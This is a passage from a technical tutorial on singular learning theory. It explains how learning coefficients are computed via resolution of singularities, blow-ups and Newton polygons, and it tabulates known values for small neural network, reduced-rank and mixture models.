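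$$\int_0^1\varepsilon^{z+\lambda-1}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}d\varepsilon=\frac{(m-1)!}{(z+\lambda)^m},$$

and the multiplicity $m$ is the order of the pole.

*Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) defines λ without using poles, as the supremum of the exponents $s$ for which $K^{-s}$ has a finite integral near the best parameters. For $K = w^4$, the integral of $|w|^{-4s}$ near zero is finite exactly when $s$ is below ¼, so λ = ¼.

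### Products of powers

The zeta function is convenient because the integral of a product of powers splits into one-variable integrals. Suppose that in coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_d$ we have $K=u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, and that the integral also contains a factor $u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}$. Such a factor usually comes from the Jacobian, the amount by which a change of coordinates stretches volume. Over the unit cube,

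$$\int u_1^{2k_1z+h_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_dz+h_d}\,du=\prod_{i=1}^d\frac1{2k_iz+h_i+1}.$$

Each coordinate with $k_i>0$ contributes a pole at $-(h_i+1)/(2k_i)$. The largest pole therefore gives

$$\lambda=\min_i\frac{h_i+1}{2k_i},$$

and $m$ is the number of coordinates that reach the minimum together. For $a^2b^2$ the zeta function is $1/(2z+1)^2$, so λ = ½ and $m=2$, as the volume gave.

Multiplying $K$ by a function that stays between two positive constants changes neither λ nor $m$, so such factors can be dropped. The region of integration must be bounded, though. The blogger David Kewei Lin tried $xy$ on the whole positive quadrant and found that the set where $xy<t$ has infinite area for every $t>0$.

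### One blow-up

Polar coordinates turn $K=a^2+b^2$ into a product of powers. With $a=r\cos\theta$ and $b=r\sin\theta$, $K=r^2$ and the Jacobian is $r$, so $2k=2$, $h=1$ and $\lambda=(h+1)/(2k)=2/2=1$.

Algebraic geometers do the same thing with slopes in place of angles, which keeps everything polynomial. Put $a=u$ and $b=uv$, so that $v=b/a$ is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. Then

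$$K=u^2(1+v^2),\qquad\text{Jacobian}=|u|.$$

The factor $1+v^2$ is never zero, so only $u$ affects λ, which is again 1. The slope $b/a$ is infinite on the $b$ axis, so we also need a second set of coordinates, $a=uv$ and $b=u$, which gives the same λ.

Each set of coordinates is a chart. The two charts overlap, and together they cover a new surface, which is the plane with the origin replaced by the set of all lines through it. Replacing a point in this way is called a blow-up. The inserted set of lines, which is $u=0$ in either chart, is called the exceptional divisor. Gerraty and Murfet's slides, *Expectations and the Exceptional Divisor* (2025), use this example next to $a^2b^2$, which needs no blow-up.

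In higher dimensions, one can blow up a line or a larger smooth set as well as a point. Blowing up a set defined by $r$ coordinate equations gives a Jacobian with exponent $r-1$, as *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds* (2011) show. For a sum of $d$ squares, blowing up the origin gives $h=d-1$ and $2k=2$, so λ = $d/2$, the coefficient of a regular model.

### Hironaka's theorem

Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of coordinates always exists. Watanabe uses an analytic version due to Michael Atiyah, which Lin (2011), in *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics*, states in coordinates. Let $f$ be a real-analytic function near the origin of $d$-dimensional space, not constant, with $f(0)=0$. Then there are a neighbourhood $W$ of the origin, a $d$-dimensional analytic manifold $M$ (a space that charts cover, as in the blow-up) and an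 analytic map $g:M\to W$ with three properties:

1. The map $g$ is proper, meaning that the set of points it sends into any closed and bounded set is itself compact.
2. Away from the points where $f$ is zero, $g$ is one-to-one and its inverse is analytic.
3. Around every point of $M$ where $f\circ g$ is zero there are coordinates $u$ in which
$$f(g(u))=a(u)\,u_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots u_d^{\kappa_d},\qquad |g'(u)|=b(u)\,|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|,$$
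where $|g'|$ is the Jacobian and neither $a$ nor $b$ is ever zero.

The third property is the normal crossing form. When $f$ is the divergence $K$, the exponents are all even because $K$ is never negative, so we write them as $2k_i$.

The second property lets us rewrite the zeta function as an integral over $M$, because $g$ can fail to be one-to-one only over the zeros of $f$, which have no volume. By the first property, the part of $M$ above the closed and bounded parameter region is compact, so finitely many charts cover it. Lin's proof divides the integral among these charts with smooth weights, which turns the zeta function into a finite sum of the product integrals above. The leading coefficients are all positive, so the largest pole cannot cancel, and λ is the smallest $(h_i+1)/(2k_i)$ over all coordinates in all charts. The multiplicity $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that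 reach this minimum in a single chart.

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution $g$ exists but doesn't give a formula for it. *How to Resolve Singularities?* explains that one builds $g$ as a finite sequence of blow-ups. The hard part of the theorem is choosing what to blow up next in many dimensions and showing that the process stops. With two variables the choice is easy, because one blows up any point where $K$ is not yet in normal crossing form.

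### Three blow-ups for a cusp

Suppose a model predicts a normal variable with variance 1 and mean $a^2-b^3$, and the true mean is zero. Apart from a factor of ½, the divergence is

$$K=(a^2-b^3)^2 .$$

The best parameters form the curve $a^2=b^3$, which is smooth except for a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. Near any other point of the curve, $K$ grows quadratically with distance from the curve, so the local coefficient there is ½.

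At the origin, start with $a=a_1b_1$, $b=b_1$. This gives

$$K=b_1^4\,(a_1^2-b_1)^2,\qquad\text{Jacobian}=|b_1|.$$

The exceptional divisor $b_1=0$ has ratio (1+1)/4 = ½. The rest of the zero set, called the strict transform of the curve, is the parabola $b_1=a_1^2$. It is smooth but tangent to the exceptional divisor at the origin, so these coordinates do not give normal crossing form.

Blow up that point with $a_1=a_2$, $b_1=a_2b_2$:

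$$K=a_2^6\,b_2^4\,(a_2-b_2)^2,\qquad\text{Jacobian}=|a_2^2\,b_2|.$$

The Jacobian is the old one, $b_1=a_2b_2$, times the new one, $a_2$, which gives $a_2^2b_2$, so the new divisor $a_2=0$ has ratio (2+1)/6 = ½. Three lines pass through the origin: $a_2=0$, $b_2=0$ and $a_2=b_2$. At most two of them can be coordinate axes in two dimensions, so we need one more blow-up.

With $a_2=u$, $b_2=uv$ we get

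$$K=u^{12}\,v^4\,(1-v)^2,\qquad\text{Jacobian}=|u^4\,v|.$$

The line $u=0$ meets $v=0$ at one point and $v=1$ at another, and no three lines meet at a point. Each blow-up also has a second chart, which gives the same ratios and no further bad crossings.

| Part of the zero set | Power of $K$ ($2k$) | Power in the Jacobian ($h$) | $(h+1)/(2k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exceptional divisor | 4 | 1 | ½ |
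| Second exceptional divisor | 6 | 2 | ½ |
| Third exceptional divisor | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
| The curve itself | 2 | 0 | ½ |

The smallest ratio is 5/12, and only one divisor has it, so λ = 5/12 and $m=1$.

We can check this against the volume definition. Throughout the box $|a|\le\varepsilon^{1/4}$, $|b|\le\varepsilon^{1/6}$, which has area $4\varepsilon^{5/12}$, we have $K\le4\varepsilon$. Away from the cusp, the near-optimal points form a strip along the curve with area of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. At $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$ these orders of magnitude are $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, so the neighbourhood of the cusp has a larger area than the strip along the rest of the curve. Lowering the coefficient from ½ to 5/12 reduces the free energy by only $\frac1{12}\log n$, or about 0.77 at $n=10{,}000$.

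### Weights and Newton polygons

Composing the three blow-ups gives $a=u^3v$ and $b=u^2v$. We could have guessed the exponents 3 and 2, because they make $a^2$ and $b^3$ scale alike. Multiplying $a$ by $t^3$ and $b$ by $t^2$ multiplies $K$ by $t^{12}$ and area by $t^5$, which gives the coefficient 5/12 directly. Where $b$ is positive, the single substitution $a=u^3s$, $b=u^2$ with $u>0$ can replace the three blow-ups. It gives $K=u^{12}(s^2-1)^2$, with Jacobian $2u^4$.

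The Newton polygon is a systematic way to find the weights. For $f=a^2-b^3$, we plot the exponents of each term as a point, here (2,0) and (0,3), and take the convex hull of everything above and to the right of these points, including the points themselves. Its one slanted edge joins the two points. The diagonal from the origin enters the polygon through this edge at a point $(t,t)$ with $t/2+t/3=1$, so $t=6/5$. The reciprocal, 5/6, is the threshold of $f$, and because $K=f^2$ we halve it to get 5/12.

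The reciprocal appears because of how terms scale under weights $(p,q)$ perpendicular to an edge. Every term on the edge scales by the same power $N$, so the edge lies on the line $px+qy=N$. The diagonal meets this line where $t(p+q)=N$, so $1/t=(p+q)/N$. This is the exponent of area divided by the exponent of $f$, the same ratio as for an exceptional divisor.

The earlier examples come out just as quickly:

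- For $a^2+b^4$, the edge joins (2,0) to (0,4). The diagonal enters at 4/3, so λ = ¾.
- For $a^2b^4$, the polygon has a single corner at (2,4). The diagonal enters at (4,4), on the horizontal side, so λ = ¼ and $m=1$.
- For $a^2b^2$, the diagonal enters exactly at the corner (2,2), so λ = ½ and $m=2$. In general, $m$ is the codimension of the face where the diagonal enters, which is 1 on an edge and 2 at a corner.

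This shortcut works only under a condition called nondegeneracy. For each bounded edge or corner, the polynomial formed from the terms of $f$ that lie on it must not vanish together with all its first derivatives at any point whose coordinates are all nonzero. When the condition holds, a theorem of Alexander Varchenko shows that $f$ can be resolved by substitutions in which each old coordinate is a product of powers of new ones. For a function that is never negative, such as $K$, any zero of these polynomials is a minimum, so the first derivatives vanish there automatically. The condition then requires only that none of the polynomials has a zero whose coordinates are all nonzero.

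For the cusp, all three terms of $K=a^4-2a^2b^3+b^6$ lie on one edge, so the edge polynomial is $K$ itself, which is zero along the whole curve $a^2=b^3$. $K$ is therefore degenerate, and we have to use $f$, which is nondegenerate, and halve its threshold. Jaudon's rule is that the threshold of such an $f$ is the smaller of 1 and $1/t$ if some edge polynomial has a zero off the axes, and $1/t$ otherwise. The 1 is the ratio of the curve $f=0$ itself.

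Applying the polygon directly to the cusp's $K$ would also have given 5/12, but only because 5/12 is below the curve's ratio of ½. For $K=(a-b)^2$, the diagonal enters the polygon at (1,1), which suggests λ = 1, but the true value is ½. Lin proves that the polygon's value is still an upper bound for a degenerate function. Using $c=a-b$ as a coordinate fixes this example, since the polygon of $c^2$ gives ½. For complex curves in the plane, there are always coordinates in which the polygon gives the correct value. Varchenko proved this for isolated singularities, and *Reading the log canonical threshold of a plane curve singularity from its Newton polyhedron* (2024) extends it to non-isolated ones.

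### Simplifying K first

For statistical models, $K$ is an integral of logarithms, and resolving it directly can take a lot of work. Computer programs can resolve polynomials, but Lin found that on his statistical examples they typically took an extremely long time and produced many charts. It usually helps to replace $K$ with something simpler.

The first tool is the rule for dropping factors that stay between two positive constants. Lin calls two functions comparable if they differ only by such a factor. For example, the tanh unit's divergence is comparable to $a^2b^2$ near the origin.

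The second tool uses the ideal generated by functions $f_1,\dots,f_r$, which is the set of all combinations $h_1f_1+\dots+h_rf_r$ with analytic coefficients $h_i$. Lin shows that if two lists of functions generate the same ideal, then their sums of squares are comparable, so they have the same λ. For example, $K=a^2+(a+b^2)^2$ is the sum of squares of $a$ and $a+b^2$. These generate the same ideal as $a$ and $b^2$, because the functions in each pair are combinations of those in the other. So $K$ has the same λ as $a^2+b^4$, which is ¾.

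This helps with many models, such as discrete models with hidden variables, because one can often write them as a regular model whose parameters are polynomials in new parameters. Near a best parameter, $K$ is then comparable to the sum of squared differences between those polynomials and their true values, which contains no logarithms. Lin's library for the algebra program Singular tests nondegeneracy and computes thresholds of ideals generated by monomials. His resource page, *Singular Learning*, also lists a library for another program, Macaulay2. That library uses Newton polyhedra, which extend the polygon to more than two variables.

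### Why the choice of resolution does not matter

Blowing up different points to resolve the same $K$ can produce different charts, exponents and lists of ratios, but λ and $m$ stay the same. The zeta function is defined without a resolution, and changing variables doesn't alter the value of its integral. Since a function has only one analytic continuation, the largest pole and its order don't depend on the resolution used to find them. This is what Watanabe means by calling λ a birational invariant, where a birational map is one that is invertible except on a thin set.

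Unnecessary blow-ups illustrate the point. Suppose two divisors cross, one with ratio $(h_1+1)/(2k_1)$ and the other with $(h_2+1)/(2k_2)$. Blowing up the crossing produces a divisor on which the powers of $K$ add, and the powers in the Jacobian add with one more. Its ratio is

$$\frac{(h_1+1)+(h_2+1)}{2k_1+2k_2},$$

which always lies between the two old ratios. In the cusp example, blowing up the point where the third divisor meets the curve gives 6/14, or about 0.429, which is between 5/12 and ½. The minimum stays where it was.

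The same check catches a common mistake, using $h/(2k)$ in place of $(h+1)/(2k)$. The function $a^2b^2$ needs no blow-up, but if we blow up the origin anyway, we get $K=u^4v^2$ with Jacobian $|u|$. The ratios $(h+1)/(2k)$ are 2/4 and 1/2, so λ is still ½ and $m$ is still 2. One set of public lecture notes makes this mistake in the same example and gets ¼.

Even in an unfinished resolution, each exceptional divisor's ratio is an upper bound on λ, because further blow-ups can only add ratios to the list. Blowing up a point where the lowest-degree terms of $K$ have degree $s$ shows that λ is at most $d/s$. For the cusp, this bound is 2/4, and the third blow-up lowers it to 5/12.

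The prior and the boundary of the parameter region can both change λ. If the prior vanishes at the best parameters, its powers add to $h$. For $K=w^2$, λ is ½ with a prior that is positive at $w=0$, and 1 with a prior proportional to $|w|$. Jeffreys' prior removes the advantage of singular models in this way. The boundary can matter if a best parameter lies on it. Lin computes λ for $xy^2$ near the corner of two wedges. It is ½ where $0\le y\le x$ and ⅔ where $0\le x\le y$. The second value is larger because the function vanishes fastest on the line $y=0$, which that wedge touches only at the corner. When the boundary matters, one has to resolve the functions that define it together with $K$.

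Using complex numbers in place of real ones can also change the threshold, and most of the algebraic geometry literature concerns the complex log canonical threshold, which is never more than 1 for a single function. For $x^2+y^2+z^2$ the real threshold is 3/2, as it should be for a regular model with three parameters, while the complex one is 1. Over the complex numbers, $x^2+y^2+z^2=0$ defines a surface, which contributes a ratio of 1, but over the real numbers its only solution is the origin. Jaudon shows that the real threshold is always at least as large as the complex one.

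The letters also vary between sources. The letter $k$ is particularly confusing, since it is half the exponent of $K$ in Watanabe's work and the exponent of the Jacobian in the IMPANGA notes.

| Source | Exponent of the function | Exponent of the Jacobian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe; Gerraty and Murfet | $2k$ | $h$ | $(h+1)/(2k)$ |
| Lin | $\kappa$ | $\tau$ | $(\tau+1)/\kappa$ |
| Jaudon | $N$ | $\nu-1$ | $\nu/N$ |
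| *IMPANGA lecture notes* | $a$ | $k$ | $(k+1)/a$ |

Lin also writes the zeta function with $-z$ in place of $z$, so his λ is the smallest pole and is positive. He calls the multiplicity θ. His threshold for an ideal is twice the λ of the corresponding sum of squares.

### The algebraic geometry to learn, and what to leave

Reading Watanabe's 2009 book requires these parts of geometry and algebra:

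- real-analytic functions, meaning power series and the order to which a function vanishes at a point;
- manifolds and charts, including how to change variables in an integral and add up the contributions of several charts;
- ideals, at the level of deciding whether two lists of polynomials generate the same one;
- blow-ups, which are best learned by working examples like the cusp by hand;
- the resolution theorem as a black box, with its three properties and the reason for each.

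It does not require these:

- schemes;
- sheaves;
- cohomology;
- the proof of Hironaka's theorem.

Lin's thesis is good evidence for the second list. He quotes a modern version of the resolution theorem in the language of schemes and ideal sheaves without defining the terms, and does all his own work in coordinates.

Some courses include these subjects. In his course at KU Leuven, Windisch (2026) covered locally ringed spaces, schemes, analytic spaces and coherent sheaves of ideals in the third session, two weeks before resolution of singularities. He opened the course by asking why an algebraic geometer should care about singular learning theory, and algebraic geometers already know sheaves. A reader who comes from statistics or machine learning can do every calculation in this section without them.

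## Known coefficients of small models

The calculations so far started from a function $K$, but a statistician has to derive $K$ from a model and a guess at the true distribution. When the model predicts a mean $f(w)$ with normal noise of variance 1, $K$ is half the squared distance between $f(w)$ and the true mean, averaged over the inputs if there are any. The first problems in Zach Furman's problem set *Singular learning theory: exercises* use models of this kind and show most of the ways λ can behave.

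### Rewriting a normal mean

The normal model with variance 1 contains the same distributions whether its mean is written as $\mu$ or $\mu^3$, because every real number has exactly one real cube root. With $\mu^3$, the Fisher information is $9\mu^4$, which is zero at $\mu=0$. If the true mean is zero, then $K=\mu^6/2$, the parameters with $K\le\varepsilon$ are those with $|\mu|\le(2\varepsilon)^{1/6}$, and λ = 1/6. If the true mean is nonzero, λ is ½, as it always is with the ordinary parameterisation.

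The earlier result that λ is unchanged by a smooth, invertible change of variables does not apply here, because the cube root is not smooth at zero. The coefficients differ because a uniform prior on μ gives the mean $\theta=\mu^3$ a density proportional to $|\theta|^{-2/3}$, which is infinite at zero. The cubic model therefore puts more prior probability on means near zero, so it has a lower free energy when the true mean is zero.

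Furman also considers the case where the true parameter is only close to the singular point. If $\mu_0=0.1$, the true mean is 0.001 and λ is strictly ½. But at a tolerance of 0.01, the near-optimal interval has length 1.04, the same to three significant figures as for $\mu_0=0$. The exponent ½ appears only when $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ falls well below 0.001, which requires far more than two million data points. With ten thousand, the free energy behaves as if λ were 1/6.

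The next model has a mean that is a product of powers, $a^kb^l$. If the true mean is zero, $K=\frac12a^{2k}b^{2l}$ is already in normal crossing form, so λ = 1/(2 max(k, l)), and $m$ is 2 if $k=l$ and 1 otherwise. An example is the smallest polynomial neural network, $b(ax)^r$, whose activation function is a power. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) finds that this network has λ = 1/(2r) when the true function is zero, and ½ otherwise.

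With two parameters and one mean, the Fisher matrix has rank at most 1 everywhere, so the model is singular whatever the true distribution is. If the mean is $a+b$, every entry of the Fisher matrix is 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. In the coordinates $u=a+b$ and $v=a-b$, the divergence depends only on $u$, so λ = ½. Furman calls such a model minimally singular. One can discard the redundant direction $v$ and use the regular formula with $d=1$.

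Graziani proves a general version for polynomial networks. Let $k$ be the maximum rank of the derivative of the map from parameters to functions. If the derivative has rank $k$ at every parameter that gives the true function, and at least one of those parameters is in the interior of the parameter region, then $\lambda = k/2$ and $m = 1$. This holds because, in suitable coordinates near each such parameter, the map keeps the first $k$ coordinates and drops the others, which makes $K$ comparable to a sum of $k$ squares. The condition fails for $\mu^3$ at zero, where the rank falls from 1 to 0.

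So λ depends on how the map behaves near each parameter, and a singular point in the set of functions may not affect it. For example, if a model with one parameter $t$ predicts the mean $(t^2-1,\;t^3-t)$, the curve of possible means crosses itself at the origin, which it reaches at $t=1$ and $t=-1$. The derivative is nonzero at both values, so λ is still ½. If the model instead predicts $(t^2,t^3)$, the curve has a cusp at the origin, $K=\frac12(t^4+t^6)$, and λ = ¼.

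### One tanh unit, then several

For the network $a\tanh(bx)$ with zero truth, $K$ is not a polynomial, but we can replace it with any function that stays within constant multiples of it without changing λ or $m$. If the inputs and $b$ both lie between −1 and 1, then so does $t=bx$. For such $t$, the ratio $\tanh(t)/t$ lies between 0.76 and 1, so $K$ is between 0.58 and 1 times $\frac12\mathbb E[x^2]\,a^2b^2$. We can therefore replace $K$ with $a^2b^2$, which gives λ = ½ and $m=2$.

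Direct estimates like this get harder with more units, but a theorem can replace them. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, considers a model whose output differs from the truth by a polynomial in $x$, with coefficients that depend on the weights. $K$ is then comparable to the sum of the squared coefficients, because it is a quadratic form in the coefficients and its matrix, made of averages of powers of $x$, is positive definite. Aoyagi notes that the result extends to analytic functions such as tanh.

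Take two units and zero truth. The coefficients of $x$ and $x^3$ in $a_1\tanh(b_1x)+a_2\tanh(b_2x)$ are, up to constants, $a_1b_1+a_2b_2$ and $a_1b_1^3+a_2b_2^3$. All the later ones are combinations of these two, so $K$ is comparable to

$$(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)^2+(a_1b_1^3+a_2b_2^3)^2 .$$

We can bound λ from above by finding a large near-optimal set. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both at most $\varepsilon^{1/6}$, they range over an area of order $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, and the second square is of order ε. The first square is also of order ε if $(a_1,a_2)$ lies in a strip of width about $\varepsilon^{1/2}/\varepsilon^{1/6}=\varepsilon^{1/3}$. This set has volume of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so λ is at most ⅔.

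The bound is the exact value. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a general rule. For one input, one output, $H$ tanh units and a true function of zero, the rule adds the powers in the series for tanh (1, 3, 5 and so on) in order until the total reaches $H$, using a fraction of the last power if needed. The number of powers used, including the fraction, is 2λ. With two units, the sum uses the 1 and a third of the 3, so 2λ = 4/3. With a hundred units, the first ten powers sum to exactly 100, so λ = 5, while half the parameter count is 100. The paper proves only that the rule gives an upper bound, but reports that for one input the bound agrees with the coefficients already known.

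### Products of two matrices

Reduced-rank regression is a linear network with one hidden layer. It predicts $y=BAx$ plus normal noise, where $A$ is an $H\times M$ matrix and $B$ is $N\times H$. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for every choice of sizes in 2005. Let $r$ be the rank of the true product, and let $p$, $q$ and $s$ be $M-r$, $N-r$ and $H-r$. Rearranged slightly, the formula is

$$\lambda=\frac{r(M+N-r)}2+\rho .$$

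If the largest of $p$, $q$ and $s$ is at least the sum of the other two, then ρ is half the product of the two smaller ones and $m=1$. Otherwise

$$\rho=\frac{2(pq+qs+sp)-p^2-q^2-s^2+\delta}8 ,$$

where δ = 0 and $m=1$ if $p+q+s$ is even, and δ = 1 and $m=2$ if it is odd.

With $M=N=H=2$ there are eight parameters, so half the parameter count is 4. The formula gives:

| True rank | $r(M+N-r)/2$ | ρ | λ | $m$ |
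|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/2 | ½ | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Aoyagi's more general formula for deep networks gives the same three values. The rearranged version also reproduces the values that *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) gives for five outputs and three inputs. With three hidden units, these are 9/2, 11/2, 13/2 and 15/2 for true ranks 0 to 3, all below 12, which is half the parameter count.

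We can explain the values in the 2×2 case by counting parameter directions. At rank 2, both matrices are invertible. Four of the eight directions change $A$ and $B$ in ways that cancel in the product, and the other four change its four entries, so the model is minimally singular with λ = 4/2. At rank 1, three directions change the product to first order. Of the other five, three leave the product unchanged, and two behave like $a$ and $b$ in $a^2b^2$. Together, these two add ½ to λ, as much as a fourth first-order direction would, but they also raise $m$ to 2.

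At rank 0, the largest family of solutions consists of pairs in which $A$ has rank 1 and $B$ sends the image of $A$, which is a line, to zero. Such an $A$ has three degrees of freedom and such a $B$ has two, so these solutions form a five-dimensional set in the eight-dimensional parameter space. This set has codimension 3, which gives the bound λ ≤ 3/2, and the bound is exact.

Furman asks for the formula when all the widths equal $h$, which is $(3h^2+2hr-r^2)/8$, plus $\frac18$ if $h-r$ is odd. As the true rank $r$ increases from 0 to $h$, the coefficient rises from about $\frac38h^2$ to $\frac12h^2$, while half the parameter count stays at $h^2$. Drton and Plummer use this dependence on the true rank to explain why the BIC tends to select ranks that are too small, even when its penalty is based only on the dimension of the set of matrices.

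Adding hidden units soon stops increasing λ. For 2×2 matrices, when the true matrix is zero, λ is 3/2 with two hidden units and 2 with three or more. A network with 100 hidden units has 400 parameters, but it still computes only a 2×2 matrix.

### Deep linear networks

Aoyagi extended the formula to a product of $L$ matrices, with layer widths $H_1,\dots,H_{L+1}$. Let $r$ again be the rank of the true product, and subtract it from every width to get excess widths $M_s=H_s-r$. Only the narrow layers count. They are the $\ell+1$ layers, with excess widths adding up to $S$, for which $\ell M_s\le S$ inside the group and $\ell M_s>S$ outside it. With $a=S-\ell(\lceil S/\ell\rceil-1)$,

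$$\lambda=\frac{r(H_1+H_{L+1}-r)}2+\frac{a(\ell-a)}{4\ell}+\frac{S^2}{4\ell}-\frac14\sum M_s^2 ,\qquad m=a(\ell-a)+1,$$

where the sum runs over the narrow layers. If any excess width is zero, only the first term remains and $m=1$. Adding a bias vector to each layer raises λ by half the number of outputs, because all the biases together amount to one free shift of the output.

When every layer of a linear network has width 10 and the true matrix is zero, λ is 50 for one matrix, 37.5 for two, 30 for five and 27.5 for ten, while the parameter count rises from 100 to 1,000. Aoyagi concludes that λ decreases with depth and gives this as one reason deep linear networks are effective.

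However, λ stops falling at ten matrices in this example. Depth lowers λ only when the true matrix has low rank, and if it has full rank, λ is 50 at every depth. The theorem also assumes that the true function is linear and that its rank is at most the narrowest width, as *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) states.

Depth can also make λ a poor summary of the free energy. With twenty matrices of width 10 and zero truth, λ is still 27.5 but $m$ is 101. At $n=10{,}000$, $\lambda\log n$ is 253, and the term we subtract from it, $(m-1)\log\log n$, is 222. Because these terms nearly cancel, we can infer little from them about the free energy at that sample size, and the first would dominate only with vastly more data.

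### Nonlinear networks and mixtures

For tanh networks with several inputs, the known results are mostly bounds on λ. Kurumadani's rule covers any non-polynomial analytic activation function that is zero at zero, including swish, and allows the true network to have some hidden units. For a network with 784 inputs, 100 tanh units and 10 outputs, and zero truth, it gives λ ≤ 500, while half the parameter count is 39,700. But the same bound follows from the fact that the network fits perfectly when all 1,000 output weights are zero, since 500 is half their number. The bound can also be too high. Applied to the 2×2 linear network with zero truth, the rule gives 2, and the true value is 3/2.

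ReLU is not analytic, so the resolution theorem does not apply to it directly. For networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi divides the input space into regions where a fixed set of units is active, so that the network is linear in each. Aoyagi then groups the hidden units accordingly and gets an exact λ as a sum of reduced-rank coefficients, one for each group. Using this formula requires knowing how the true network's units fall into groups and the rank of each group.

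Mixtures are the best-known example outside neural networks. The simplest has two normal components with variance 1, unknown means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and an unknown weight α, so half the parameter count is 3/2. If the data come from two components, λ = 3/2. If they come from a single normal distribution, λ = ¾, which we can explain by hand.

Suppose the true mean is zero and α is bounded away from 0 and 1. The mixture matches the true distribution when their moments match. The mixture's mean is $u=\alpha\mu_1+(1-\alpha)\mu_2$, and its second moment exceeds the true one by $u^2+\alpha(1-\alpha)v^2$, where $v=\mu_1-\mu_2$. So $K$ is comparable to $u^2+v^4$, and the learning coefficient is ½ + ¼ = ¾. α does not affect it.

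Drton and Plummer checked both values by simulation. At each of six sample sizes from 50 to 100, they drew 200 datasets and computed the marginal likelihood with ten million draws from the prior. They fitted a line to twice the log of the ratio of the marginal likelihood to the true distribution's likelihood, against $\log n$. The slope should be −2λ. They got −2.98 for two-component data, where the theoretical value is −3, and −1.62 for data from a single normal distribution, where it is −1.5. The second slope is a little off, as one might expect at sample sizes this small, but it is far from the −3 expected from the parameter count.

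Other models with known coefficients include restricted Boltzmann machines, naive Bayesian networks, tree models with hidden variables and factor analysis.

### An exact algorithm for two parameters

Each of these results needed a separate proof. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give what they believe is the first algorithm that computes the local learning coefficient exactly for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients.

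The algorithm uses the Newton polygon, which can give the wrong answer in some coordinates, as the example $(a-b)^2$ showed. It therefore tests whether an edge polynomial has a root whose multiplicity is too high. If so, it substitutes $y+bx^p$ for $y$, with $b$ and $p$ read from that edge, and repeats the test.

The substitutions may never end. For example, $K=((1-x)y-x)^2$ is zero along the curve $y=x+x^2+x^3+\dots$. Each substitution removes one term of the series, and the polygon gives 1, then ¾, then ⅔, approaching the true value of ½ without reaching it. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that one can stop after at most $(d_y+\frac12)d_x$ steps, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the degrees of the polynomial in $x$ and $y$. If the polygon still fails the test at that point, λ is one over the multiplicity of the root that causes the failure. In this example, the bound is five steps and λ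 is ½.

They tried it on polynomial networks in which every layer reuses one 2×2 weight matrix, whose entries are polynomials in two parameters. With one layer, $K$ is comparable to $u^2+v^4$ after a change of coordinates, so λ is ¾, as for the mixture. With squaring as the activation function, λ is ¼, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124 at depths two to five. All the computed values fit the formula $3(r-1)/(4(r^L-1))$ for activation $x^r$ and depth $L$, a pattern that would be hard to spot in noisy estimates.

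The five-layer case took 220 seconds, most of it spent multiplying out the polynomial, and three of the larger cases did not finish within an hour. The number of parameters is a bigger limit, because the change of coordinates doesn't extend readily to three or more variables. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no method for those cases that avoids resolving the singularities. They suggest applying the algorithm to large networks by freezing all but two weights, which would give the exact coefficient of that slice if $K$ is comparable to a polynomial on it.

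### The values in one place

| Model | Truth | Half the parameter count | λ | $m$ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean $\mu^3$ | mean 0 | ½ | 1/6 | 1 | exact |
| Normal, mean $a+b$ | any | 1 | ½ | 1 | exact |
| $a\tanh(bx)$ | zero | 1 | ½ | 2 | exact |
| Two tanh units, one input | zero | 2 | ⅔ | 1 | exact |
| 100 tanh units, one input | zero | 100 | 5 | 2 | exact |
| 100 tanh units, 784 inputs, 10 outputs | zero | 39,700 | ≤ 500 | – | bound |
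| Two 2×2 matrices | rank 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 3/2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | exact |
| Ten 10×10 matrices | zero | 500 | 27.5 | 1 | exact |
| Two-component normal mixture | one component | 3/2 | ¾ | 1 | exact |

Researchers testing estimators of λ use the reduced-rank and mixture rows most. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) uses both, and *Learning under Singularity* (2024) reports an estimate of 6.329 for a reduced-rank model whose exact λ is 6.

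The only networks in the table with many layers are linear, so each one multiplies its input by a single matrix, however many parameters it has. The nonlinear networks have one hidden layer, and the table gives only an upper bound for those with more than one input. Nobody has an exact coefficient for a nonlinear network of practical size, so an estimator that is accurate on deep linear networks has not been tested on the kind of singularities that a trained transformer may have. Each value also depends on the true distribution, for example through the rank of the true matrix, and we don't know the corresponding quantity for a network trained on text.

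## Following the proof of the free energy formula

The coefficients in that table all come from $K$, which involves no data. The free energy depends on the data, but the derivation from volumes ignored their randomness. Watanabe's proof includes this randomness and shows that it changes the free energy by an amount that stays bounded as $n$ grows.

Windisch traces the proof's strategy to earlier work on singular integrals by mathematicians around Vladimir Arnol'd, who studied how integrals of $e^{-nK}$ behave for large $n$. In lecture slides, Pepin Lehalleur (2024) presents Watanabe's argument as theirs plus a noise term, "with a lot of additional work to deal with the fluctuations". *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) gives the steps in detail for the case where the model can represent the true distribution exactly. The paper is about prediction error,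 but the same estimates lead to the free energy.

### One parameter and seven steps

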